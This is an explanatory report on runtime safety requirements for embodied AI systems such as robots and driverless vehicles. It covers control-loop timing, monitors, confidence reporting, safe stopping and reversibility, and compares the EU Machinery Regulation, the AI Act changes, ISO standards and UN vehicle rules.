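# Runtime monitoring, confidence reporting and reversibility requirements for embodied AI systems

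## How a robot's decision becomes a movement, and the four checks on it

An embodied AI system is a machine in which an AI model chooses at least some of the movements. Robot arms, humanoid robots and driverless cars can all be embodied AI systems. The machine works in a loop, measuring its surroundings, computing a movement and carrying it out. Engineers used to write separate programs for recognising objects, deciding what to do and planning a motion. Now one large neural network often does all three, and its output reaches the motors within a fraction of a second.

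Runtime requirements apply while this loop is running, unlike tests before a sale or inquiries after an accident. Four matter most here: the robot should sense enough of its surroundings, it should report how likely it is to succeed, something should watch the execution and be able to interrupt it, and actions that nobody can undo should get special treatment. For example, when a wheeled robot with one arm carries a glass of water from the sink to the table in a kitchen where a person is cooking, all four requirements apply at different points of the loop.

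### From camera image to motor

The loop starts when cameras record the room and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position and load. Software uses these measurements to estimate where the glass, the table and the person are. A planner divides the errand into steps: drive to the sink, grasp the glass, drive to the table, set the glass down. For the current step, a model issues an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that it produces all at once before it takes in new sensor data. A low-level controller converts each movement into commands for the joints, and the motors turn. This motion produces the first external effect, meaning a change that the machine makes in the world outside itself.

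The model that issues the chunks is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Interpretation happens inside the network and need not produce anything a person can read. Not every robot uses a VLA. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT Astra tidied an unfamiliar kitchen by calling a humanoid's ready-made skills, such as picking, placing and opening a drawer.

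Each level runs at its own speed, and Humanoid's *KinetIQ*, a robot maker's description of its own control software, gives figures for all of them. The planner works over seconds to minutes. The VLA runs ten times a second. Each chunk covers one to two seconds, and the robot carries out the chunk's movements at 30 to 50 per second. A whole-body controller runs 50 times a second, above a layer that runs 1,000 times a second to absorb impacts. *Introducing Helix 02*, from Figure, another maker of humanoids, gives rates of the same order, with 200 joint targets a second and 1,000 corrections a second for balance and contact. In the company's January 2026 demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen, completing 61 actions in four minutes without human help.

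Large models are slow by these standards. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) considers a controller that expects a command every 20 milliseconds. π0, a VLA with three billion parameters, takes 46 milliseconds for the first part of its computation alone, and a version of the larger OpenVLA tuned for speed still takes 321 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that π0 takes 76 milliseconds in total to generate actions, excluding network delay. Humanoid reports 34 milliseconds for its own model on a data-centre chip, so hardware helps, but this is still longer than one 20-millisecond control step.

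The robot can pause between chunks until the model has finished, or it can continue along the old chunk while the model computes the next. In most recent work the robot keeps moving, because pauses change the dynamics that the model learned in training. However, this increases the observation age, the time between a measurement and the movement based on it. Suppose that a chunk covers one second, that the robot executes only the first half of it (which is common, according to Black and colleagues), and that the model needs 76 milliseconds to compute the next chunk. The last movement the robot executes from the chunk is then based on a camera image almost 0.6 seconds old. A person walking through the kitchen at an ordinary pace covers about 70 centimetres in that time.

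Shorter chunks would reduce the age of the data behind each movement, but Black and colleagues note that they also make the motion jerky, because successive chunks may follow different strategies, such as passing an obstacle on the left and then on the right. Their method freezes the movements that the robot will carry out while the model computes the next chunk, and fits the rest of that chunk to them. A two-armed robot using this method struck a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds. This is good evidence that a robot can do precise work despite delay, but it doesn't show that the robot can react in time to a person who steps into its path, because the model cannot revise the frozen movements even if the cameras record the person.

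Before the errand, a person can limit the robot's speed and force or forbid it to handle glassware. At the planning level, a person has seconds to read a plan and refuse it. Within a chunk, there is no time to inspect anything, because a simple reaction to something seen takes about a quarter of a second, and a controller running at 50 commands a second sends about a dozen in that time. The person can then only press a stop button, which acts on a movement already under way. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* concludes that a nominal supervisor "offers little protection if intervention is practically impossible".

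### The four checks in the kitchen

Sensing coverage is the share of the relevant surroundings and hazards that the sensors can detect under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a head camera may show a puddle at noon and miss it in the evening, the arm holding the glass hides part of the floor, and an open refrigerator door hides the person. Extra sensors can fill particular gaps. Figure's robot, for example, has palm cameras for objects that the hand hides and fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams. Gaps in sensing also weaken every later step. Stanford Law School describes an action model and a safety layer that depend on the same camera, with a pallet blocking the view. The safety layer may then confirm the model's mistake.

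A confidence report is a system's estimate, given as a number or other signal, of how likely its perception or action is to be right. The kitchen robot might report a 0.98 chance that the object is a glass and a 0.7 chance of grasping it without a slip. A report can accompany the interpretation, the plan or the chunk, and it is most useful before the movement begins, when the robot can still ask the person for help. Its usefulness also depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is actually right.

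Once the arm is moving, a runtime monitor watches the execution and raises an alarm if it departs from what is expected or allowed. Humanoid, for example, trains its model to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. While the estimate falls towards zero, the task is on track. If it levels off, perhaps because the glass keeps slipping out of the gripper, the planner can retry, change the goal or call for help. An alarm is only useful if something acts on it. When time is short, that is often a protective layer, a controller separate from the AI model that can limit, replace or stop the model's commands.

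Researchers score monitors by the episode, which is one attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or timeout. The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm. If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether the attempt would have succeeded, so experimenters have to let some robots continue after an alarm. This is more acceptable when the robot is handling a plastic cup than when it is handling boiling water. Scoring also needs to account for speed, because a robot that moves faster but fails more often may achieve less. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), a study of faster execution for VLAs, therefore counts successes per unit of time, including the time the robot spends waiting for the model.

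Reversibility concerns what can be done if an action turns out to be wrong. If the robot sets the glass on the wrong table, it can pick the glass up again. This is called rollback, which means returning the machine, and as far as possible its surroundings, to an earlier safe state. If the glass breaks, the robot can at best sweep up and fill another one. This is called compensation, which means making up for an effect that cannot be exactly undone. Designers need to define formally how close to the earlier state is close enough. The robot should check reversibility during planning, before it commits to an action, and again after a failure, to work out which remedies are left.

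| Step | Typical time scale | What a person can do | Checks that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and interpretation | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds with a VLA | Improve lighting and camera positions beforehand | Sensing coverage, confidence report |
| Planning | Seconds to minutes | Read, change or refuse the plan | Confidence report, reversibility |
| Action chunk | Covers one to two seconds | Watch, and press stop | Confidence report, runtime monitor |
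| Low-level control | 1 to 20 milliseconds per command | Set speed and force limits beforehand | Runtime monitor |
| Movement and external effect | Until everything is at rest | Press stop, catch, repair | Runtime monitor, reversibility |

### Why a movement is not like a software action

Software agents, which book flights or edit files, also need monitors and ways to undo their actions. The most obvious difference is that timing matters more for a robot. A delay that would annoy a chatbot's user may make a robot spill the full glass it is holding.

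The deeper problem is restoring the state of the world. A programmer can restore a database from a saved copy after a mistake, but *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) notes that no such copy can erase a robot collision, and that only further physical actions can respond to one. A failed movement also leaves no complete record of what it changed. According to *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), it may have moved objects, altered materials, used up supplies and changed which tools are available, and the robot must find out what it can still recover before it plans again.

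Both robots and software agents take some actions that can be undone and some that cannot. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the consequences of physical AI "physically irreversible" without qualification, which is too strong, since a robot that puts a glass on the wrong table can move it back. Software agents send payments and delete records, which can be hard to undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running software agents, separates reverting an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect outside the system, and finds that the ability to undo outside effects is the rarest. Robots differ from software agents in that nearly everything they do has an effect outside the system.

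A stop is also a movement that somebody has to plan and check. Cutting the power is a safe way to stop a fixed factory arm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains why this fails for a walking robot, which falls over without power and so has to be actively balanced into a standstill. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds that a fallback controller can manage this only from some postures and speeds. The robot has to stay within that set at all times, because the stop button could be needed at any moment. The goal of such a stop is what engineers call a minimal risk condition, the stable state that a vehicle or robot should reach when it cannot continue its task. The kitchen robot has wheels and will not topple so easily, but hard braking throws the water forward, and a robot that halts in front of the stove may block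 the person's way out.

### When detection has to happen in real time

Monitoring every movement at full rate takes a lot of resources, and constant alarms train people to ignore them. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (Partnership on AI, September 2025) offers a way to decide where to focus monitoring. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and halts the agent or calls in a human.

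Partnership on AI argues that the need for monitoring depends on an action's stakes, its reversibility, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. Financial transfers are hard to reverse, unlike work in a test environment. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory across sessions can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed procedure. Because no single control catches every failure, Partnership on AI recommends layers of controls before an action, during it and across a series of steps. It also concedes that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agent.

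The argument concerns digital agents and rests more on analogy with other safety-critical industries than on measurement. Much of it also applies to robots. A robot moving a plastic cup in an empty room needs less watching than one carrying hot oil past a child, and an arm bolted to a bench can do less damage than one on wheels. But stakes are harder to judge in advance for a robot. A command to transfer money can be recognised before it runs, whereas the stakes of a movement depend on where people are at that moment. A harmless swing of the arm can become dangerous if a cook steps closer. A robot that sorts its actions by stakes therefore depends on its sensor coverage, and may have to sort them again partway through a chunk.

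*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* therefore lists real-time monitoring among the requirements that carry over from digital AI but must be reformulated for machines with bodies. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) attempts this reformulation with a governance layer separate from the robot's AI. Even for software agents, mature infrastructure for monitoring at the scale of their deployment did not yet exist in July 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. Madhulika Srikumar is also an author of the 2025 report.

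### Execution monitoring since Shakey

The idea of monitoring a robot as it carries out a plan is more than fifty years old. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute ran from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had a television camera, a range-finder and "cat-whisker" touch sensors, and it pushed painted boxes around rooms that the researchers had arranged to be almost free of shadows. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) explained that a robot must check whether its plan is working because no software model fully captures the outside world.

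Shakey's monitor was a program called PLANEX, described in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971). A planning program, STRIPS, supplied the sequence of actions, the statements each action depended on and the statements it was expected to make true. From these, PLANEX worked out a list of statements that had to be true at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before each action, PLANEX checked these lists from the end of the plan backwards and continued from the latest point whose statements all held. If the final list held, the task was complete. If no list held, PLANEX requested a new plan. The robot could thus skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed.

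In Fikes's worked example, the robot has to push three boxes together, but its map is wrong. It bumps into a box missing from the map, backs away, takes a picture and tries another route. It then discovers that two of the boxes are already side by side and skips that push. Finally, it finds that a door it had recorded as open is closed, and plans a detour through another room.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) reduces the monitor's job to three questions at every step: whether the plan so far has produced the expected results, which part has to come next, and whether the robot can carry out that part in the current state of the world. These are still good questions, but a VLA has no list of statements to test, so designers of newer monitors have to get the expected results another way, often by training on past episodes. The questions also don't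 cover whether a failed step can be undone. The robot with the glass may not get a second attempt, whereas Shakey could bump into a wooden box, back off and try again without harm.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on the four checks comes from several kinds of sources, each with its own limits. Laws and technical standards show what manufacturers and operators must do, though not whether it works. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, and formal definitions specify exactly what it proves, but a real kitchen may not meet those assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers count successes, failures and alarms under known conditions, usually for a few tasks and one or two robots. In simulation, they can test a complete oversight layer in thousands of situations too dangerous to stage, but the simulator may not model people and friction realistically. Records from deployed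 machines cover real streets and workplaces, but they depend on what operators log and disclose. Accident investigations can reconstruct how several checks failed together in a single event. They cannot establish how often the same checks prevented an accident.

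## What laws and standards require while a machine is running

Rules for robots and driverless vehicles cover stopping in the most detail. They contain a fair amount on detecting people, little on reporting confidence, and almost nothing on undoing what a machine has done. This is partly because engineers worked out how to stop machinery safely long before any machine could estimate its own chance of success. Which rules apply depends on the machine. A humanoid in a European factory comes under machinery law and a driverless taxi under vehicle law, while international standards supply technical detail. Standards are voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal), EU authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

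### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's main law for robots is Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The directive assumed that every moving machine had a driver who rode on it, walked beside it or held a remote control. In a 2021 document, the European Commission gave this assumption as one reason for a new law. Another was doubt about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale.

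Annex III of the Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. Manufacturers must meet them but can choose how. If an objective can't be met given the state of the art, they must come as close to it as possible. The Regulation excludes many household appliances, which other EU rules cover, so in this example the kitchen robot with the glass of water works in a canteen.

Under the Machinery Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Both may be necessary, depending on the risk assessment. A canteen kitchen is not an enclosed zone, so a robot working there has to detect the cook. The regulation does not specify the detection range, the minimum share of people the sensors must detect, the lighting conditions in which they must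 work, or how old an observation can be. The manufacturer has to derive these from its own risk assessment or from a technical standard.

Under the provisions on supervision, a supervisor watches the machine remotely but does not have to watch it all the time. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are working. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. It must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while following a supervisor's order.

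This division of labour fits the time scales of the control loop, because a supervisor who receives an alert has seconds at best to respond. Under a separate provision on ergonomics, designers must avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. The supervisor therefore depends on alarms, but the Regulation sets no limit on missed or false alarms. The duty to report "unforeseen" situations is especially demanding, because the runtime monitor must detect problems its designers did not anticipate.

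Faults and logic errors in a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. Three further duties apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

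A protective layer can quite easily keep a robot arm within a permitted space by comparing the arm's position with fixed boundaries. Keeping the robot to its assigned task is much harder. If a robot tips a glass over a hot pan, its arm may be well inside the permitted space, and a controller that receives only positions and speeds cannot determine whether pouring was part of the task.

The record of decisions is also narrow. It covers only the safety system, and its only purpose is to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the law. Suppose a VLA chooses the robot's movements and a conventional controller limits them. The record must include the controller's decisions, but it doesn't have to include the VLA's output. An investigator could then learn when the controller braked but not why the robot was moving toward the cook. A separate log of interventions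 and safety software versions must run for five years.

The provision closest to a confidence report requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to tell its operators in a comprehensible way what it is going to do and why. A display reading "taking glass to table 4" would seem to satisfy this, even if the robot's confidence that its grasp is secure is only 0.7 and nobody sees that number.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

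Most AI models in machines, including most VLAs, stop learning before delivery. The duties on movement space, recording and planned actions apply to them only if they count as self-evolving. This classification also affects which products need outside certification. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that manufacturers must always have assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. Two of these are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

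The Regulation does not give a technical definition of the term. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads it broadly to include models whose parameters no longer change, because it sees the risk as coming from the capability that training produced. For example, a frozen network that looks for anomalies on a production line still reacts to patterns that nobody programmed. DGUV Forum (2025), the magazine of Germany's statutory accident insurers, partly supports this concern. It explains that AI systems are deterministic at their core, but that very small changes in conditions can make them appear unpredictable from outside, and that classical methods cannot rigorously prove their safety.

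*Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a presentation by the Austrian industry association Metalltechnische Industrie, takes the opposite position, that fully trained AI falls outside the two categories. It relies on recital 55 in the Regulation's preamble, which slides by VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, also cite. Both sides have a financial interest, since Intertek sells the kind of assessment that its reading would require, and the associations' members would have to pay for it.

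The wording favours the associations. Annex III requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, which makes little sense for a model that cannot change after sale. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained model counted as self-evolving, the term would add nothing. But Intertek has the better argument about safety, because a frozen model can misjudge a new situation as badly as one that is still learning. Software updates make the distinction even less clear, because a company that retrains its model every month changes the behaviour of its whole fleet, although no robot learns by itself.

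Third-party assessment under these two categories depends on whether machine learning ensures a safety function, so a VLA that only handles dishes falls outside them on either reading, as long as a conventional controller is responsible for safety. The duties on movement space, recording and planned actions do not depend on this. On Intertek's reading, they apply to the canteen robot with its frozen VLA. On the associations' reading, they do not, and only the general rule that control systems must not cause hazardous situations remains.

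Some frozen models may need third-party assessment by another route, because the Regulation puts devices that detect people on a separate list. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the minutes of an April meeting, manufacturers can certify products on that list themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Reviewers were going through about 670 existing standards at the time, and participants were concerned about gaps on AI. A camera that uses a frozen neural network to detect people could therefore still need assessment by a notified body.

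The official guide to the Machinery Regulation had not settled the question by November 2026. The *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026), from the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group that is drafting the guide, notes a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters by November, on corruption of control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The group had not fully approved the draft chapter on AI safety functions and was still finishing the one on autonomous mobile machines. Even when finished, the guide will not be binding. In an April discussion of seat belts, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text.

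### How machinery left the AI Act's direct regime

A robot with AI in its safety system would also have come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, whose strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) complained in *Embodied AI* that the two laws together created "confusing and tangled requirements". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of the overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. Almost the only parts of the Act that apply to products in Section B are the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, a provision on real-world testing and the closing articles.

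The change was an amendment presented at short notice and long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting. VDMA wanted machinery out of the AI Act, but warned during the negotiations that a partial solution could cause more confusion than it removed, and would rather have kept the original rules.

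The high-risk duties will return through machinery law. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties for high-risk AI in products begin. It must reflect the relevant requirements of the AI Act's section on high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

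Four articles in that section matter most while a robot is running:

- Article 12 requires a system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. This could reach further than the Machinery Regulation's record, because it concerns the AI system as a whole. Article 19 sets a minimum of six months for keeping the logs.
- Article 13, on transparency, requires instructions that give the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may become dangerous.
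- Article 14 requires that the people in charge can detect anomalies, override or reverse an output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, which a provider can achieve partly through backups and fail-safe plans.

These articles suit software better than robots. The accuracy stated in an instruction manual is an average, and a warning that a particular grasp is about to fail would help a robot's user more. An output is also harder to reverse when it is a movement the robot has already finished. The Commission has some freedom to adapt the requirements, because it must "reflect" them but need not copy them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that the real effect will depend on the content of the delegated act.

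Its reach will also depend on the meaning of "self-evolving". The AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs third-party assessment for health or safety reasons. If frozen models do not trigger that assessment, the new requirements will not apply to many robots. Regulation 2026/1744 also redefined "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A VLA that moves a heavy arm near people could therefore still count as a safety component, even if its maker intends it only for washing dishes.

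### Standards for robots, and why some cannot simply be switched off

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete application around it. It prescribes mechanisms such as protective stops, emergency stops and speed limits. Where people share the robot's space, it provides for limits on contact force or for a minimum distance, which engineers calculate from speeds and stopping times. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. Its 2014 edition treats wrong autonomous decisions as a separate hazard, which is unusual among machinery standards of that age.

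IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification on sensors that protect people, addresses confidence reporting most clearly. It provides for sensors that supply confidence information with a measurement. A controller that combines several sensors could use this information to give a doubtful reading less weight or to slow the robot down. The information covers only the measurement, so a laser scanner could report that dust has made its reading less reliable, but not whether the gripper will drop a glass. A technical specification also ranks below a full international standard.

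Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine. They can cut the power at once, brake under power and then cut it, or brake and leave the power on. Cutting the power at once suits a fixed arm but topples a balancing robot, and a simple model shows how quickly. Treat the robot as a stiff pole that pivots freely at the ankle, with its centre of mass at a height *h* of 90 centimetres. If the centre of mass starts at rest a small distance *x*₀ away from the point directly above the ankle, the distance after *t* seconds is roughly

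*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ cosh(*t*/*T*), with *T* = √(*h*/*g*) ≈ 0.3 seconds,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Two centimetres become about 20 after 0.9 seconds, and by then the robot is toppling. Real humanoids also have knees and hips that fold when the motors go limp. Brakes can lock those joints, but a locked robot in the middle of a step still tips over.

A balancing robot must therefore keep its power on after a stop, or first sit or crouch into a posture that is stable without power. Either way, stopping requires working motors, sensors and balance software. A simple relay can cut power to a fixed arm regardless of what the software is doing, so the protective layer is independent of the system it restrains, whereas in a humanoid the two share much of their equipment.

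The Machinery Regulation can accommodate a humanoid that needs power to stay upright, though with difficulty. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the energy supply to its actuators, unless operational reasons require power and the system monitors and maintains the stop. An emergency stop must not create additional risks but may trigger protective movements, so a controlled crouch could qualify. These stopping rules do not apply to travel, which has its own rules on braking and immobilisation. The hardest rule to meet is that a power interruption must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. A humanoid whose battery died while it was carrying a tray of glasses would break this rule unless it had reserve power and used it in time.

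ISO is drafting a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that consultation within the committee had begun and several stages remained before publication. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover robots under a person's full remote control or hazards from loads such as molten metal or acids. A second part is planned to cover the integration of these robots into particular applications. For household and other non-industrial robots, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

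### Operating limits and safe stops for vehicles

Vehicle law addresses more explicitly the conditions in which a machine should be able to operate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, fully automated vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It deals with sensing coverage through each system's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its maker designed it, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Its concept of safety also includes the system's failure to detect something because of fog or low sun, even though no component has failed.

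The vehicle must recognise when it is reaching the edge of its domain or when a part has failed, and respond. It may slow down, request remote help or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which the regulation defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". An applicant for approval must describe how the system handles failures and what triggers a request to a human operator. The vehicle must also record events such as minimal risk manoeuvres, failures and collisions.

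A remote operator may order a minimal risk manoeuvre, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still, but may not drive the vehicle. This resembles the supervisor's role in machinery law. Because a minimal risk manoeuvre can leave the vehicle in a bad place, the European Commission also allows an operator to have it creep to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The rule is sensible, because a car on a railway crossing can be stable and stopped but not safe. For the same reason, the legal definition does not transfer well to robots. A humanoid may need to end in a crouch, and a robot holding a pan of hot oil may need several movements to put the pan back on the stove before it stops.

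UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver remains available. The original version applied at speeds up to 60 km/h and required sensors to detect at least 46 metres ahead, or about 2.8 seconds of travel. The system must check itself for failures and ask the driver to take over when it can't continue. If the driver does not respond, it normally begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It must also record these events. A 2022 amendment raised the speed limit to 130 km/h, and the Council of the European Union listed the regulation among those up for further changes in June 2026.

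At the same session, the UN's vehicle forum voted on 24 June to adopt two sets of rules for cars with no driver at all (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The first is a UN Regulation, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries with other systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment.

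Neither vehicle law nor machinery law clearly covers small delivery robots. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that UN expert groups consider delivery robots and urban shuttles possible candidates for their own vehicle category.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal agency approves a model before sale. Regulators act mostly after sale, through investigations, recalls and compulsory crash reports, though some states, such as California, require permits for driverless operation. In China, the industry ministry must approve each model before sale, much as European authorities do. Since November 2023 it has also run a pilot programme that allows selected models with automated driving on designated roads.

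Both countries helped lead the work on the Global Technical Regulation, along with the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to the Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Their national rules may still differ. A country that votes for such a regulation has to put it through its own rule-making process, but may decide not to adopt it. A country can also add to the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs records one delegate's account of a national regulation that builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

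### Prescribed mechanisms or a safety argument

A dispute about guards illustrates the choice between prescribing safety mechanisms and asking for an argument that the machine is safe. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing the risks of machinery, would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocking guards are impractical. At the April 2026 meeting of the European Commission's expert group, France objected that this appeared incompatible with the Machinery Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Some participants replied that guards should not be the only lawful solution. According to the Commission's minutes, the group agreed that the draft needed more work.

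Prescriptive rules are practical to inspect, because an inspector can see whether a guard is in place and test whether the stop button overrides the start button. They also tell small manufacturers what to build and leave large ones no room to argue that they needn't build it. But such rules are based on the machines their drafters had in mind and can be unsuitable for others. A canteen robot would be useless in a cage, and an unconditional requirement to cut the power would make a humanoid fall.

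UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly by Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case has to address, but it doesn't prescribe particular sensors or a number of test miles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, similarly describes the UN regulation as a framework without a single performance threshold. *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, from ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, welcomes the UN rules as rigorous and focused on outcomes.

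This approach can cover a confidence report even if no law requires one. If a company argues that its robot is safe because the robot slows down when its confidence is low, the company has to show that low confidence precedes failure. The weakness is that the company writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so the authority needs enough expertise to notice hazards the company has left out. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation, supports the UN rules but describes them as the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

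A test based on measured outcomes would be more objective, and EU vehicle law contains one. Regulation 2022/1426 treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Applying this test takes a lot of data. Suppose that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. If an automated fleet has the same rate, the probability that it drives *n* million miles without a death is e^(−*n*/100), which falls to 5% only at about 300 million miles. A company whose fleet had caused no deaths would need to drive that far to show with 95% confidence that it does better than people, and a software update could change the fleet's death rate.

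A mix of prescriptive rules and safety cases seems best for the four checks. Prescriptive rules work well for stop functions and event logs, because engineers know how these fail and inspectors can test them. Sensing coverage and confidence thresholds depend more on the place and the task, so a safety case with evidence from that setting is more useful than a universal number. The Commission reached a similar conclusion for driverless vehicles in the preamble to Regulation 2022/1426, where it explains that these systems are so complex that performance requirements and tests need to be supplemented by the manufacturer's safety documentation.

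Perlo and colleagues argue that current rules for robots are ill-suited to machines with high autonomy and continuous learning, and they want testing and certification to be mandatory for embodied AI. They also favour industry-led standards to provide clarity until legislation arrives, clearer rules on liability, and more safety research. In Europe, a certification duty covering all embodied AI would mean that nobody first had to decide whether a frozen model counts as evolving. Certification would still be a check before use, so its value for a robot whose behaviour changes with each update would depend on later monitoring.

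### Does any rule require reversibility?

None of these instruments requires that a machine's effects be reversible, but a few provisions come close. Under the Machinery Regulation, a control that produces a hazardous effect must respond only to a deliberate action. Cartridge-operated impact tools may need a set sequence of actions before they fire. Machines that spray pesticides must let the operator stop the spraying immediately, and they must not leak, since the chemical cannot be recovered from a field. These provisions restrict irreversible effects, but the law contains no general duty to classify actions by reversibility.

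Other provisions require that the machine or its output can be corrected, but not its physical effects. The duty to keep a self-evolving machine correctable applies to the robot and not to the glass it has broken. The AI Act's power to "reverse" an output is the closest in wording to a requirement to undo physical effects, and the delegated act could give it that meaning, for example by requiring a robot to put down what it has picked up. Reaching a minimal risk condition means moving to the next safe state, not returning to an earlier one. A robot that ruins a customer's belongings and then stops correctly may therefore have met every runtime requirement discussed here.

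| Instrument | Sensing coverage | Confidence report | Monitoring and interruption | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Enclosed zone, or detection of people, animals and obstacles; no figures | None; "self-evolving" machines announce planned actions | Stop functions, alerts to a supervisor, one-year record for "self-evolving" machines | Only safeguards against accidental triggering |
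| AI Act duties due in machinery law by August 2028 | General robustness | Accuracy in the instructions, not for each action | Event logs, human oversight, halt in a safe state | Power to reverse an output |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Where distance monitoring protects people | None | Protective and emergency stops, speed and force limits | None |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Through risk assessment | None as such; wrong decisions count as a hazard | Through risk assessment | None |
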